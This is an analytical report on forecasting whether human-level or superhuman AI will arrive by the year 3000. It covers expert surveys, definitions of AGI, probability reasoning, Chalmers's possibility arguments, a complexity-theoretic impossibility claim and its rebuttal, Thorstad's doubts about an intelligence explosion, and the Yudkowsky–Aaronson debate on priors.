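# Predicting human-level or superhuman AI by the year 3000: the evidence, the standards of proof, and what the prediction means for research

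## What it means to predict AI by the year 3000

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do what people do with their minds, such as proving theorems, translating texts or planning a journey. Forecasts of when machines will match people at all such work are nearly as old as the field. When Michie surveyed British and American computer scientists in 1973, almost none expected human-level computing within twenty years, and their answers were split roughly between 20 years, 50 years and longer. Luke Muehlhauser describes the survey in a review of AI forecasts that he wrote for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and last revised in 2016.

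Most forecasts since then have also concerned the coming decades. A prediction for the year 3000 is in one respect more modest, because it only requires that somebody build human-level or superhuman AI at some point in the next thousand years or so. People who find this likely tend to think that a thousand years is plenty of time. Skeptics reply that nobody alive has evidence about the year 2900, and that a claim nobody can check should not decide what scientists work on. The two sides are often answering different questions, and they often mean different things by "human-level".

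### Where the threshold lies

In this report, human-level AI means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task at least as well as a human. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, means AI that far exceeds the best humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. Etzioni described it similarly in a 2016 survey, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, 2017).

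Other writers define human-level AI differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a harder test than the one above because it includes manual work, such as wiring a house, and requires machines to cost less than people. OpenAI's charter sets a lower bar, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could be 51%, and work that nobody pays for does not count. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) asked forecasters about "powerful AI", which exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.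 This definition leaves out physical work and allows AI to fall short in up to 5% of those domains.

Muehlhauser shows how many choices go into a definition of AI. His own definition is a machine that can do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list as well as the median paid worker, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the human's cost. Someone who cares about jobs might prefer 70% of occupations at human cost. Someone who worries about losing control of AI might require the skill of the 90th-percentile worker in only a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, at any price. Each choice gives a different forecast, and Muehlhauser complains that forecasters rarely say which they have made.

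The choice of wording can change a predicted date by decades. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave machines a 50% chance of doing every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance of doing every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why they are 69 years apart. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain the later date by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation conflicts with the survey's instructions for the occupation question, which were to "think feasibility, not adoption".

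Sarma and colleagues are right that capability and deployment need separate forecasts. A computer scientist who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be correct.

Some people hold that AGI, loosely defined, is already here. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Huang had defined AGI earlier that year as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, as R&D World reported in *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus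 object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who claim AGI has arrived replace the term's old meaning, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, with benchmark scores or a share of paid work. They are plainly right about the billion-dollar app, which is too low a standard to need a forecast to the year 3000.

Superhuman AI is a separate threshold from human-level AI, but it may not be far beyond it. Muehlhauser notes that machine skills are uneven, so a machine that has only just reached human level at its last remaining task will probably be far above human level at many others. The median respondent to Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Thirty years is a small part of a millennium, so someone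 who expects human-level AI by 2500 would need a particular reason to call superhuman AI by 3000 unlikely, such as a ceiling on intelligence close to the human level.

### Deadlines and dates

In this debate, a probability is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how confident somebody is. A person who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow should be just about willing to risk £7 to win £3 if it rains. This definition suits human-level AI because its first arrival can happen only once, if at all, so nobody can count how often it happens in repeated runs of history.

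Let *T* be the year somebody first builds human-level AI, with *T* infinite if nobody ever does. A deadline forecast gives the probability that this happens by a fixed year, such as P(*T* ≤ 3000) = 0.8. A date forecast estimates *T* itself, usually by giving its median, the year *m* for which P(*T* ≤ *m*) = 0.5.

People give different forecasts when asked for the probability of AI by a given year than when asked for the year it reaches a given probability, though in theory the two should agree. Grace and colleagues randomly gave half of their respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. Respondents with fixed years put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those with fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Because the assignment was random, the wording of the question alone doubled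 the estimate. This is a reason not to treat any median as accurate to the nearest decade.

The probability of arrival by 3000 can never be lower than the probability of arrival by 2100, because every history in which the machine exists by 2100 is also one in which it exists by 3000:

P(*T* ≤ 3000) = P(*T* ≤ 2100) + P(2100 < *T* ≤ 3000)

The probability that AI arrives between 2100 and 3000 cannot be negative, so the probability that it arrives by 3000 is at least as high as the probability that it arrives by 2100. In *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky gave "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Anyone who accepts those figures has to give it at least about a two-thirds chance by 3000, even without a forecast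 for the years after 2100.

Evidence that human-level AI will arrive soon is also evidence that it will arrive by 3000, but doubt about an early date need not make arrival by 3000 less likely. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, a 35% chance between 2060 and 3000, and a 15% chance of arriving later or never. Progress then disappoints her, and she cuts the chance by 2060 to 20%. If she thinks the work is merely slower than she had believed, she moves the 30 points she removed to the period between 2060 and 3000, and her total for 3000 stays at 85%. To lower that total, she would have to think it more likely that such machines are impossible, that civilisation will collapse and not recover, or that people will give up the attempt for good.

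The inequality holds only if the event and the conditions stay the same, and people who cite surveys to support distant deadlines tend to forget the conditions. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when they gave dates for high-level machine intelligence. That is a much stronger assumption over a thousand years than over twenty, so a forecaster who wants an unconditional probability for the year 3000 has to account for the chance that wars or societal collapses disrupt science.

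People can disagree by centuries about when AI will reach a milestone and still expect it before 3000, as a 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues shows. The study included 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. Participants were asked by what year, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force deciding the future. The median answer was 2045 among the worried and 2450 among the sceptics. These medians are 405 years apart, but the later one is still 550 years before 3000.

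### A sceptic who said "centuries"

*In the Year 9595*, a Scientific American column by Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, shows how easily a reader can mistake one kind of doubt for the other. Shermer (2012) reported on a conference about the singularity, the moment when machine intelligence is supposed to surpass human intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted it for 2045. Shermer distrusted anyone who predicted that the biggest event in history would happen in their own lifetime, and he wished that for once a futurist would name the year 2525 or 7510. He thought that "we are centuries away from AI matching human intelligence". He argued that neuroscientists had the complete wiring diagram of a roundworm and still could not explain how the worm "thinks", let alone reproduce a human mind in a computer.

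This is a somewhat persuasive argument about the date, but not an argument that the singularity will never happen. It also has little bearing on the year 3000, which was 988 years away when he wrote, because "centuries" could well mean three or five. His title and the years he mentions at the end come from a 1969 pop song that runs from 2525 to 9595, so his examples fall both before and after 3000, and he doesn't say whether it will happen by then. Only his closing joke, that the singularity is ten years away "and always will be", suggests "never".

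Shermer also set a different test from the ones above when he asked whether Watson, the IBM computer that beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, knew or felt that it had won. These forecasts are about what a machine can do, so a machine that did every cognitive task as well as a human would count as human-level AI even if it left Shermer's question open.

Etzioni asked when superintelligence would arrive and offered four answers: within 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in more than 25 years, and never. He rightly made "never" a separate answer, but "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 2945, so we can infer almost nothing from that answer about what a respondent would forecast for the year 3000.

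### Priors, hazard rates and calibration

A prior is the probability a person assigns to a claim before considering the specific evidence. For instance, before a patient's test result comes back, a doctor can start from the share of similar patients who have the disease. For AI, a prior might come from how often people have reached other ambitious technical goals, before anyone looks at what current systems can do.

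A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* explains a model by Tom Davidson in which every calendar year is one try at building AGI, with the same chance *p* of success. After *n* years, the probability that some try has succeeded is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, a value chosen only for illustration, this probability is about 7% over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 and about 62% over the 974 years from 2027 to 3000. A person can therefore think, without contradiction, that AGI is very unlikely in any given year, unlikely this century, and more likely than not by the year 3000. The example does not show that one in a thousand is close to the right value, and a real hazard rate would change over ten centuries as funding, knowledge and governments changed.

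Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she gave a 70% chance. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, since nobody can check calibration without them. A deadline of 3000 makes the problem worse because a forecast could be proved right in any year before then but can't be proved wrong until 3001, after everyone who made it has died.

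### Three questions in one

Arguments about AI in the distant future tend to run three questions together:

1. Is human-level or superhuman AI possible?
2. Will anyone build it by the year 3000?
3. Should that prospect change what researchers do today?

If such AI is impossible, nobody will build it. Apart from that, the answers are much freer of one another than the arguments suggest.

A science funder might think that a brain is a physical system and that a machine could in principle do whatever a brain does. She gives human-level AI a 90% chance by 3000, with nearly all of that chance after 2300, but rejects a grant application to study how to keep such machines safe. She argues that nobody can yet say how the machines will work, that researchers in 2250 will know far more about them, and that the same grant would pay for malaria research with results in ten years. She may be mistaken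 about what early research can achieve, but she can consistently believe that human-level AI is likely by 3000 and decline to fund safety work now. For her, the value of that work is roughly the chance that the machines arrive, multiplied by how much better things would go because of work done now. If that improvement is close to zero, raising the chance from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing to the work's value.

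Her refusal depends on when she expects human-level or superhuman AI to arrive. If she gave it a one-in-three chance of arriving before 2050, she could no longer leave the work to people in 2250. The prediction that it will arrive by the year 3000 is the easiest of these forecasts to defend, but by itself it is the least useful to someone awarding a grant.

Someone can also think early arrival unlikely and still want the research. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think one improbable, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI the same way. They add that two people with identical forecasts may make different decisions because their values, options, constraints and tolerance for risk differ.

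Participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study largely agreed on whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100, but disagreed about how dangerous it would be. The median sceptic gave its arrival a 90% chance and the median worried participant 88%, while they put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by the same year at 0.12% and 20% respectively. The two groups might disagree less about policy than those figures imply. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying were both "too damn high" and should lead to the same response.

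## Whether human-level and superhuman AI are possible in principle

Something is possible in principle if logic and the laws of nature allow it, regardless of the time and resources required. The human brain is the usual evidence that human-level AI is possible in this sense. Brains do everything that human-level AI would have to do, so if a brain is a physical system, at least one arrangement of matter has human-level intelligence. That leaves open whether people could build another. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), gives two arguments that they could, one from copying the brain and one from repeating what evolution did.

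Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, a slightly lower bar than matching humans at virtually every cognitive task. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

### Copying the brain

Chalmers's emulation argument has three premises:

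1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that there will be AI before long, unless something such as a war or a ban stops people from using that capacity.

In this argument, a machine is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ seems to be a machine in this sense, and Chalmers sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to roughly reproduce human behavior.

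Some dualists deny the first premise because they think a nonphysical mind acts on the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence that anything nonphysical affects the brain in a way nobody could emulate. He rightly treats the question as unsettled, because people know so little about the brain and consciousness. If human thinking depended on a nonphysical process that nobody could copy or create, human-level AI might be impossible.

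Other critics accept that the brain is physical but deny that a computer could do what it does. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued this from Gödel's theorem, which states that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The physicist Roger Penrose thought that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that people think by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers replies that human-level AI need not be a conventional computer, or a computer at all. If brains exploit an unusual quantum process, engineers could try to build a device that exploits it too. This reply supports the possibility of human-level AI but not a prediction of when it will arrive, since nobody knows how to build such a device and faster chips would not help.

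The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object to the third premise. They argue that an emulated brain could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but for this argument he measures intelligence by behaviour. A machine that produced superhuman science would transform the world whether or not it understood the science.

The second premise seems the most doubtful of the three, mainly because of the words "before long". Chalmers supports it by claiming that a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes. That may be true with unlimited computing power, but simulating every particle in a brain might need a bigger computer than anyone could build. A simulation that needed less computing power would have to leave out most of the detail, and someone would first have to discover which details matter.

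A critic could go further and say that nobody will ever adequately model a system as complex as a brain. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, lists Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, among the works that deny that machines will reach human-level intelligence any time soon. The strength of the objection from complexity depends on what an adequate model has to do. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Leeds on a given day next March, but it can simulate realistic March weather. Likewise, an emulation would have to say the sort of thing a competent person might say, but it wouldn't have to predict what a particular person will say tomorrow. A complexity argument therefore has to rule out this easier task, as well as every way of building AI that doesn't involve modelling a brain.

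### Repeating evolution

Chalmers's evolutionary argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.

Chalmers thinks people should in principle be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster than evolution did, because they have intelligence and foresight and evolution had neither. His first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and he adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to make clear what an opponent has to deny. Someone who thinks that God intervened, or that human intelligence took an extraordinary amount of luck, can then reject the premise openly.

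Our existence proves that evolution can produce intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence that evolution does so easily. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in a trillion habitable planets, everyone who asked how hard it was for evolution to produce it would be living on a planet where it succeeded. If evolution was that lucky here, engineers who tried to repeat the process on a computer might need far more attempts than they could run.

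This kind of bad luck would not matter to someone copying a brain, because brains already exist to be studied. And someone who evolves or trains an AI does not need to understand the brain. Each argument therefore largely avoids the other's weakness, although both fail if human intelligence depends on something that no artificial process can reproduce. Chalmers also mentions machine learning and direct programming as possible routes, and only one route has to work for human-level AI to be possible. He doubts that anyone will succeed by writing the whole program by hand, but he does not rule it out.

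### Defeaters and "within centuries"

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He avoids defining it as anything that prevents AI, since "there will be AI unless something prevents it" would then be trivial, as the same could be said of practically anything. If brains turned out to be impossible to emulate, for instance, the second premise of the emulation argument would be false, but this would not count as a defeater.

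Some defeaters are circumstantial, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational, such as people losing interest in building AI or governments forbidding it. Chalmers thinks motivation is the most likely obstacle to superintelligence. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they mostly agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

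Unlike a claim about what is possible in principle, a forecast for the year 3000 has to account for events that could prevent human-level AI, but many of these would only delay it. A war that set technology back by two hundred years would make most predictions for 2100 wrong but might make no difference to one for 3000. To prevent human-level AI until 3000, a ban would have to hold in every country able to build it, through thirty or forty generations of politicians. Human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization would be enough by itself to prevent it.

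Chalmers takes "before long" to mean "within centuries", and he allows decades for each further step, from AI to AI+ and from AI+ to AI++. Even four centuries from 2010 would end well before 3000, but he stipulates this timescale and doesn't derive it. In 2010, he thought human-level AI would be surprising within three decades and somewhat more likely than not before 2100. He thought the main obstacle was software, and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He acknowledged that every approach to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that a long series of failed predictions should make people more cautious.

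### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Most of the objections so far concern what brains are. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) instead grant that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that some program could in principle do it. But they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and they claim to prove that nobody can find such a program by learning from examples of human behaviour with a realistic amount of time and data.

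Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia. She collects examples, each of which pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a human might show in it. Her examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method that exists or that anyone will ever invent. Her computer has room for a program up to some fixed size. She wants a program *A* that responds to new situations in a human-like way, and van Rooij and colleagues set her a very low standard. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of human-like ones in situation *s*, her program has to satisfy

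Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction on the right is the score she would get by guessing. If two out of ten possible behaviours are human-like, it is 20%. The term ε(*n*) is a small margin added to that score, where *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. Her chance of finding such a program only has to be more than negligible.

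Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this problem is intractable, which means roughly that the work needed to solve it grows extremely fast as *n* increases. If every additional bit doubled the work, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more bits.

The proof is by contradiction and uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You are given a source of data and promised that either a short, fast program predicts the data perfectly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable. Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her own problem. You could run it on the data several times and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If the best one beat chance, you would answer that a perfect program exists, and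 otherwise that it doesn't. Her method would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so she can't have such a method.

The proof assumes that problems of this type, which computer scientists call NP-hard, have no fast solution. This is unproven, but few people dispute it. However, Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, whereas the data in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could therefore be excellent at learning how humans behave and still fail to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there would be no contradiction.

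To show that the proof goes wrong, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, yet computers have learned to do it. Even learning to tell dark pictures from light ones would be intractable. Researchers already knew that no method can learn every possible pattern, but human behaviour is a particular pattern with a great deal of structure. For instance, a record of people playing chess reflects the rules of chess. Learning methods also have built-in tendencies to look for some patterns before others, which can make an otherwise hopeless search easy. The kind of neural network that first did well on ImageNet had built-in tendencies that suited photographs.

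The proof can't be repaired just by showing that some patterns in human behaviour really are unlearnable. For example, people can encrypt a message with a secret key, and no amount of data would teach a machine to predict the result. But other people couldn't predict it either, so a machine that failed at this would do no worse than they do. Guerzhoy similarly says that a repaired proof would have to concern a learning problem that is interesting in itself.

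Guerzhoy's objection looks decisive against the proof as it stands, but it doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. He acknowledges that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is tractable or that human-level AI is inevitable. Even a correct proof wouldn't rule out human-level AI, because Dr. Ingenia's task is to imitate people, while human-level AI only has to do what people can do. A chess program can win with a move no human would consider, even though that move makes it a poor imitation of a human player. Evolution produced human intelligence without any examples of human behaviour to learn from.

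Van Rooij and colleagues apply their result to "the next few decades or so", but if they were right, it would also hold in the year 3000, because the amount of computation required would still be astronomical. A valid proof of this kind would be a much stronger objection to a thousand-year forecast than ordinary doubts about the speed of progress are.

### Faster, more numerous, better

Chalmers's argument from human-level AI to superhuman AI assumes that intelligence well above the human level is possible and that people or machines can reach it. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to hit the upper limit. That seems right, because human brains have to fit inside skulls and run on the energy from food, and engineers don't have to accept either constraint.

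Whether people could go beyond the human level soon after reaching it depends on how they got there. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Brain emulation is not, because a more accurate copy of an average brain would still have average intelligence. An emulation could help in other ways, since researchers could study it, alter it, or run it on faster hardware.

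Speed would be a considerable advantage in itself. A human-level program running a thousand times as fast as a brain would get through a thousand years of thinking in a year. It could also help to design faster computers. Suppose that computer speed doubles after every two years of the designers' working time, and that the designers are programs running on the latest machines. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the total is

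2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

According to one argument based on hardware, computers would, on paper, become infinitely fast in four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a version of the hardware argument in 1996 and predicted a singularity by 2021. He has since abandoned both the argument and the estimate. MIRI's *New Transcript* is a written record of a 2010 conversation on bloggingheads.tv in which he and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci discussed the assumptions behind a singularity.

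The easiest advantage to understand is that software can be copied. Raising and training an engineer takes over twenty years, but a program that does the same work can be copied almost immediately, provided there is a computer to run it on. Adding workers does not necessarily improve the quality of the work, however, and a thousand copies of an ordinary chess player would probably still lose to the world champion. Superhuman AI in the full sense requires both a greater amount of thinking and better thinking.

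The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He reasoned that it could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers points out that this argument assumes an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis.

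The thesis only has to hold for a limited number of generations. If each generation is δ times as capable as the last, reaching a hundred times the original capability takes log 100 / log δ generations, or 49 if each generation improves by 10% (δ = 1.1).

It could fail much earlier, though. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches about 1.21, so the machines would never become more than about 21% better than their starting point. Chalmers takes diminishing returns seriously but expects the gains to grow, if anything. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design little of significance.

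### Thorstad's case that improvement gets harder

Thorstad finds the Turing example much too weak as evidence. It concerns one moment at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that high returns would last through many rounds of self-improvement. It also relies on equating intelligence with a talent for design, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

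His most important evidence is that research tends to get harder as it proceeds. He compares it to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

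Computer chips are the most relevant example. According to Moore's law, the capacity of chips doubles about every two years. It held for decades, and people who expect an intelligence explosion often cite it. But Thorstad reports a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace only by putting far more labour and money into research. Thorstad thinks that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because good ideas would be just as hard for them to find.

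Bottlenecks would slow self-improvement further. If nine-tenths of a program's running time goes on steps that can be made instantaneous and the rest cannot be sped up, the program can run only ten times as fast. Machines that improve themselves might design a new chip in an afternoon and then wait years for somebody to mine the materials and build the factory. Physics also limits how much smaller transistors can get, since those in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

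Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Transistor counts on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. This part of his case is less convincing because it depends on the units. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers himself warned that changing the scale can make an intelligence explosion appear or disappear.

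The evidence about research productivity is stronger, but part of it supports Chalmers. Moore's law continued for those forty-three years because the amount of research grew fast enough to make up for the falling returns. Programs that can do research, and that anyone can copy, could make the amount of research grow very fast. We don't know whether that would be enough. Thorstad has good grounds for saying that nobody has shown it would be, but it is harder to accept his further view that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial.

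### Why the speed matters for 2045 and much less for 3000

Thorstad rejects the hypothesis that self-improving machines would *quickly* become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and he doesn't claim that explosive growth is physically impossible. The speed matters here because a prediction about the year 3000 could come true through much slower growth.

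Suppose somebody builds human-level AI in 2040, a date chosen only for illustration, and superhuman AI means a thousandfold increase in intelligence from there. Nobody has a unit of intelligence that would give "a thousandfold" an exact meaning, but comparing rates of growth doesn't require one. Thorstad gives the time this increase would take under three models of growth, including one from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in which growth keeps accelerating.

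| Growth in intelligence | Time to grow a thousandfold | Reached, starting from 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's accelerating model | 17.9 months | 2041 |
| Doubling every two years | 20 years | 2060 |
| 2% a year | almost 350 years | about 2390 |

Superhuman AI arrives by 2045 only in Bostrom's model. It arrives by 3000 in all three, and growth of 2% a year is enough to reach it six centuries before then. Even if human-level AI did not arrive until 2100, growth of 0.8% a year would be enough to reach superhuman AI by 3000. Somebody who predicts a singularity in 2045 therefore has to answer all of Thorstad's objections, whereas somebody who predicts superhuman AI by 3000 can accept most of them. For example, a fifty-year delay caused by a shortage of chip factories would make the 2045 prediction wrong but would not affect the prediction for 3000.

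Even slow growth has to continue if it is to produce superhuman AI. Thorstad gives the example of a well-known 1960 model in which world population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Intelligence could level off too. The series that ended at 21% would rule out superhuman AI in 3000 as well as in 2045, and so would a physical limit just above the human level. The evidence from drugs, crops and chips doesn't point to such a ceiling. People in those fields had to spend more and more to make further progress, so progress over a thousand years would depend on whether they, or their machines, kept spending.

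Someone who wanted to give human-level AI by 3000 a probability of exactly zero would have to be certain that every route to it fails, including routes that nobody has thought of yet. None of the objections above justifies that. But let *q* be the probability that human-level AI is possible at all. Then, with *T* as before the year in which somebody first builds it,

P(*T* ≤ 3000) = *q* × P(*T* ≤ 3000, given that it is possible)

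Arguments about brains and evolution can raise *q*, perhaps to 0.95, but they provide little evidence about the other factor. With *q* at 0.95, the forecast is about 86% if that factor is 0.9 and under 10% if it is 0.1. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but the proof was as good in Aristotle's time as in 1902, the year before the Wright brothers flew, so nobody could have used it to predict the date.

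## Estimating the odds from how long the attempt has lasted

People have been trying to build human-level AI since about 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field. A forecaster can try to use those seventy years to estimate the odds of success in the next thousand. In *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on*, the transcript of a 2009 video, Yudkowsky and Aaronson disagree about how to do this. Aaronson, then a computer scientist at MIT, accepted that superintelligence was compatible with the laws of physics and thought the real disagreement was about the timescale.

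Yudkowsky expected it in one to ten decades, "probably on the lower side". Aaronson's gut feeling was "a few thousand years", but his uncertainty was "in the exponent", so the wait could be hundreds of years or tens of thousands. He recalled the story that computer vision had looked like a summer project for an undergraduate in the 1960s, and said that people who build intelligent machines are competing with a billion years of evolution. He had given a similar answer a year earlier in his blog post *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), where he guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

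Yudkowsky replied that Aaronson was putting AI several times further away from us than we are from Galileo. Nobody knows what a thousand years of science can achieve, he argued, because nobody has done science for that long. He suggested that building intelligence felt extremely hard to Aaronson, who had therefore picked a number of years that sounded equally impressive rather than estimating the time. Aaronson said that this was "basically correct". He was willing to use probabilities in limited domains that he understood, but here he had named a number "as a game".

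One reader was unimpressed. "If you can't guess, just say you can't", he wrote under Aaronson's *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the blog post that announced the video. That seems a little harsh, because "somewhere between hundreds and tens of thousands of years" does contain some information. Suppose, as an illustration, that the wait from 2009 is between 100 and 10,000 years and that we spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. The stretch from 100 to 1,000 years then gets the same probability as the stretch from 1,000 to 10,000. The year 3000 was 991 years away, so

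P(*T* ≤ 3000) = log(991/100) / log(10,000/100) ≈ 50%

But Aaronson also described his uncertainty as a choice between 10³ and 10⁴ years. If the wait is between 1,000 and 10,000 years, the earliest possible date is 3009, so the probability of human-level AI by 3000 is zero. If the wait is between 100 and 100,000 years, the probability is 33%. His words fit all three ranges, so it would be wrong to cite him as predicting human-level AI by 3000 or ruling it out.

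### A wait as long as the time already spent

Yudkowsky argued that a logarithmic prior, taken literally, implies we should expect the attempt to last about as long again as it already has. In 2009 that meant another 50 or 60 years, not thousands.

To get this result, give every tenfold range of total durations the same prior probability, and assume that today is equally likely to be any moment between the start of the attempt and its success. If people have been trying for *a* years, the chance that they are still trying after *m* more years is then

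*a* / (*a* + *m*)

This probability is one half when *m* equals *a*. With *a* = 53 and *m* = 991, it is about 5%, so the same reasoning gives human-level AI about a 95% chance of arriving by 3000.

Aaronson answered that he didn't mean a prior spread over every exponent, which "doesn't exist". There are infinitely many tenfold ranges, so if each has the same probability, the total can't be one. (Mathematicians use such "improper" priors anyway, as Yudkowsky pointed out, because they can give sensible answers when combined with evidence.) Aaronson's ranges had a lower limit of a hundred or a thousand years, whereas Yudkowsky's version allowed success the following week. To defend that lower limit, Aaronson needed evidence that AI is hard, which the fifty-three years that had passed couldn't supply.

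The assumption that today is a random moment is also doubtful. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that probably many more people are interested in the timing of AI near the end of the attempt. If their number grows exponentially, about half of everyone who ever asks the question will ask it during the last doubling of that number before AI arrives. The typical asker should then expect a short wait, provided interest keeps growing until somebody succeeds. But interest can also fade while the problem remains unsolved.

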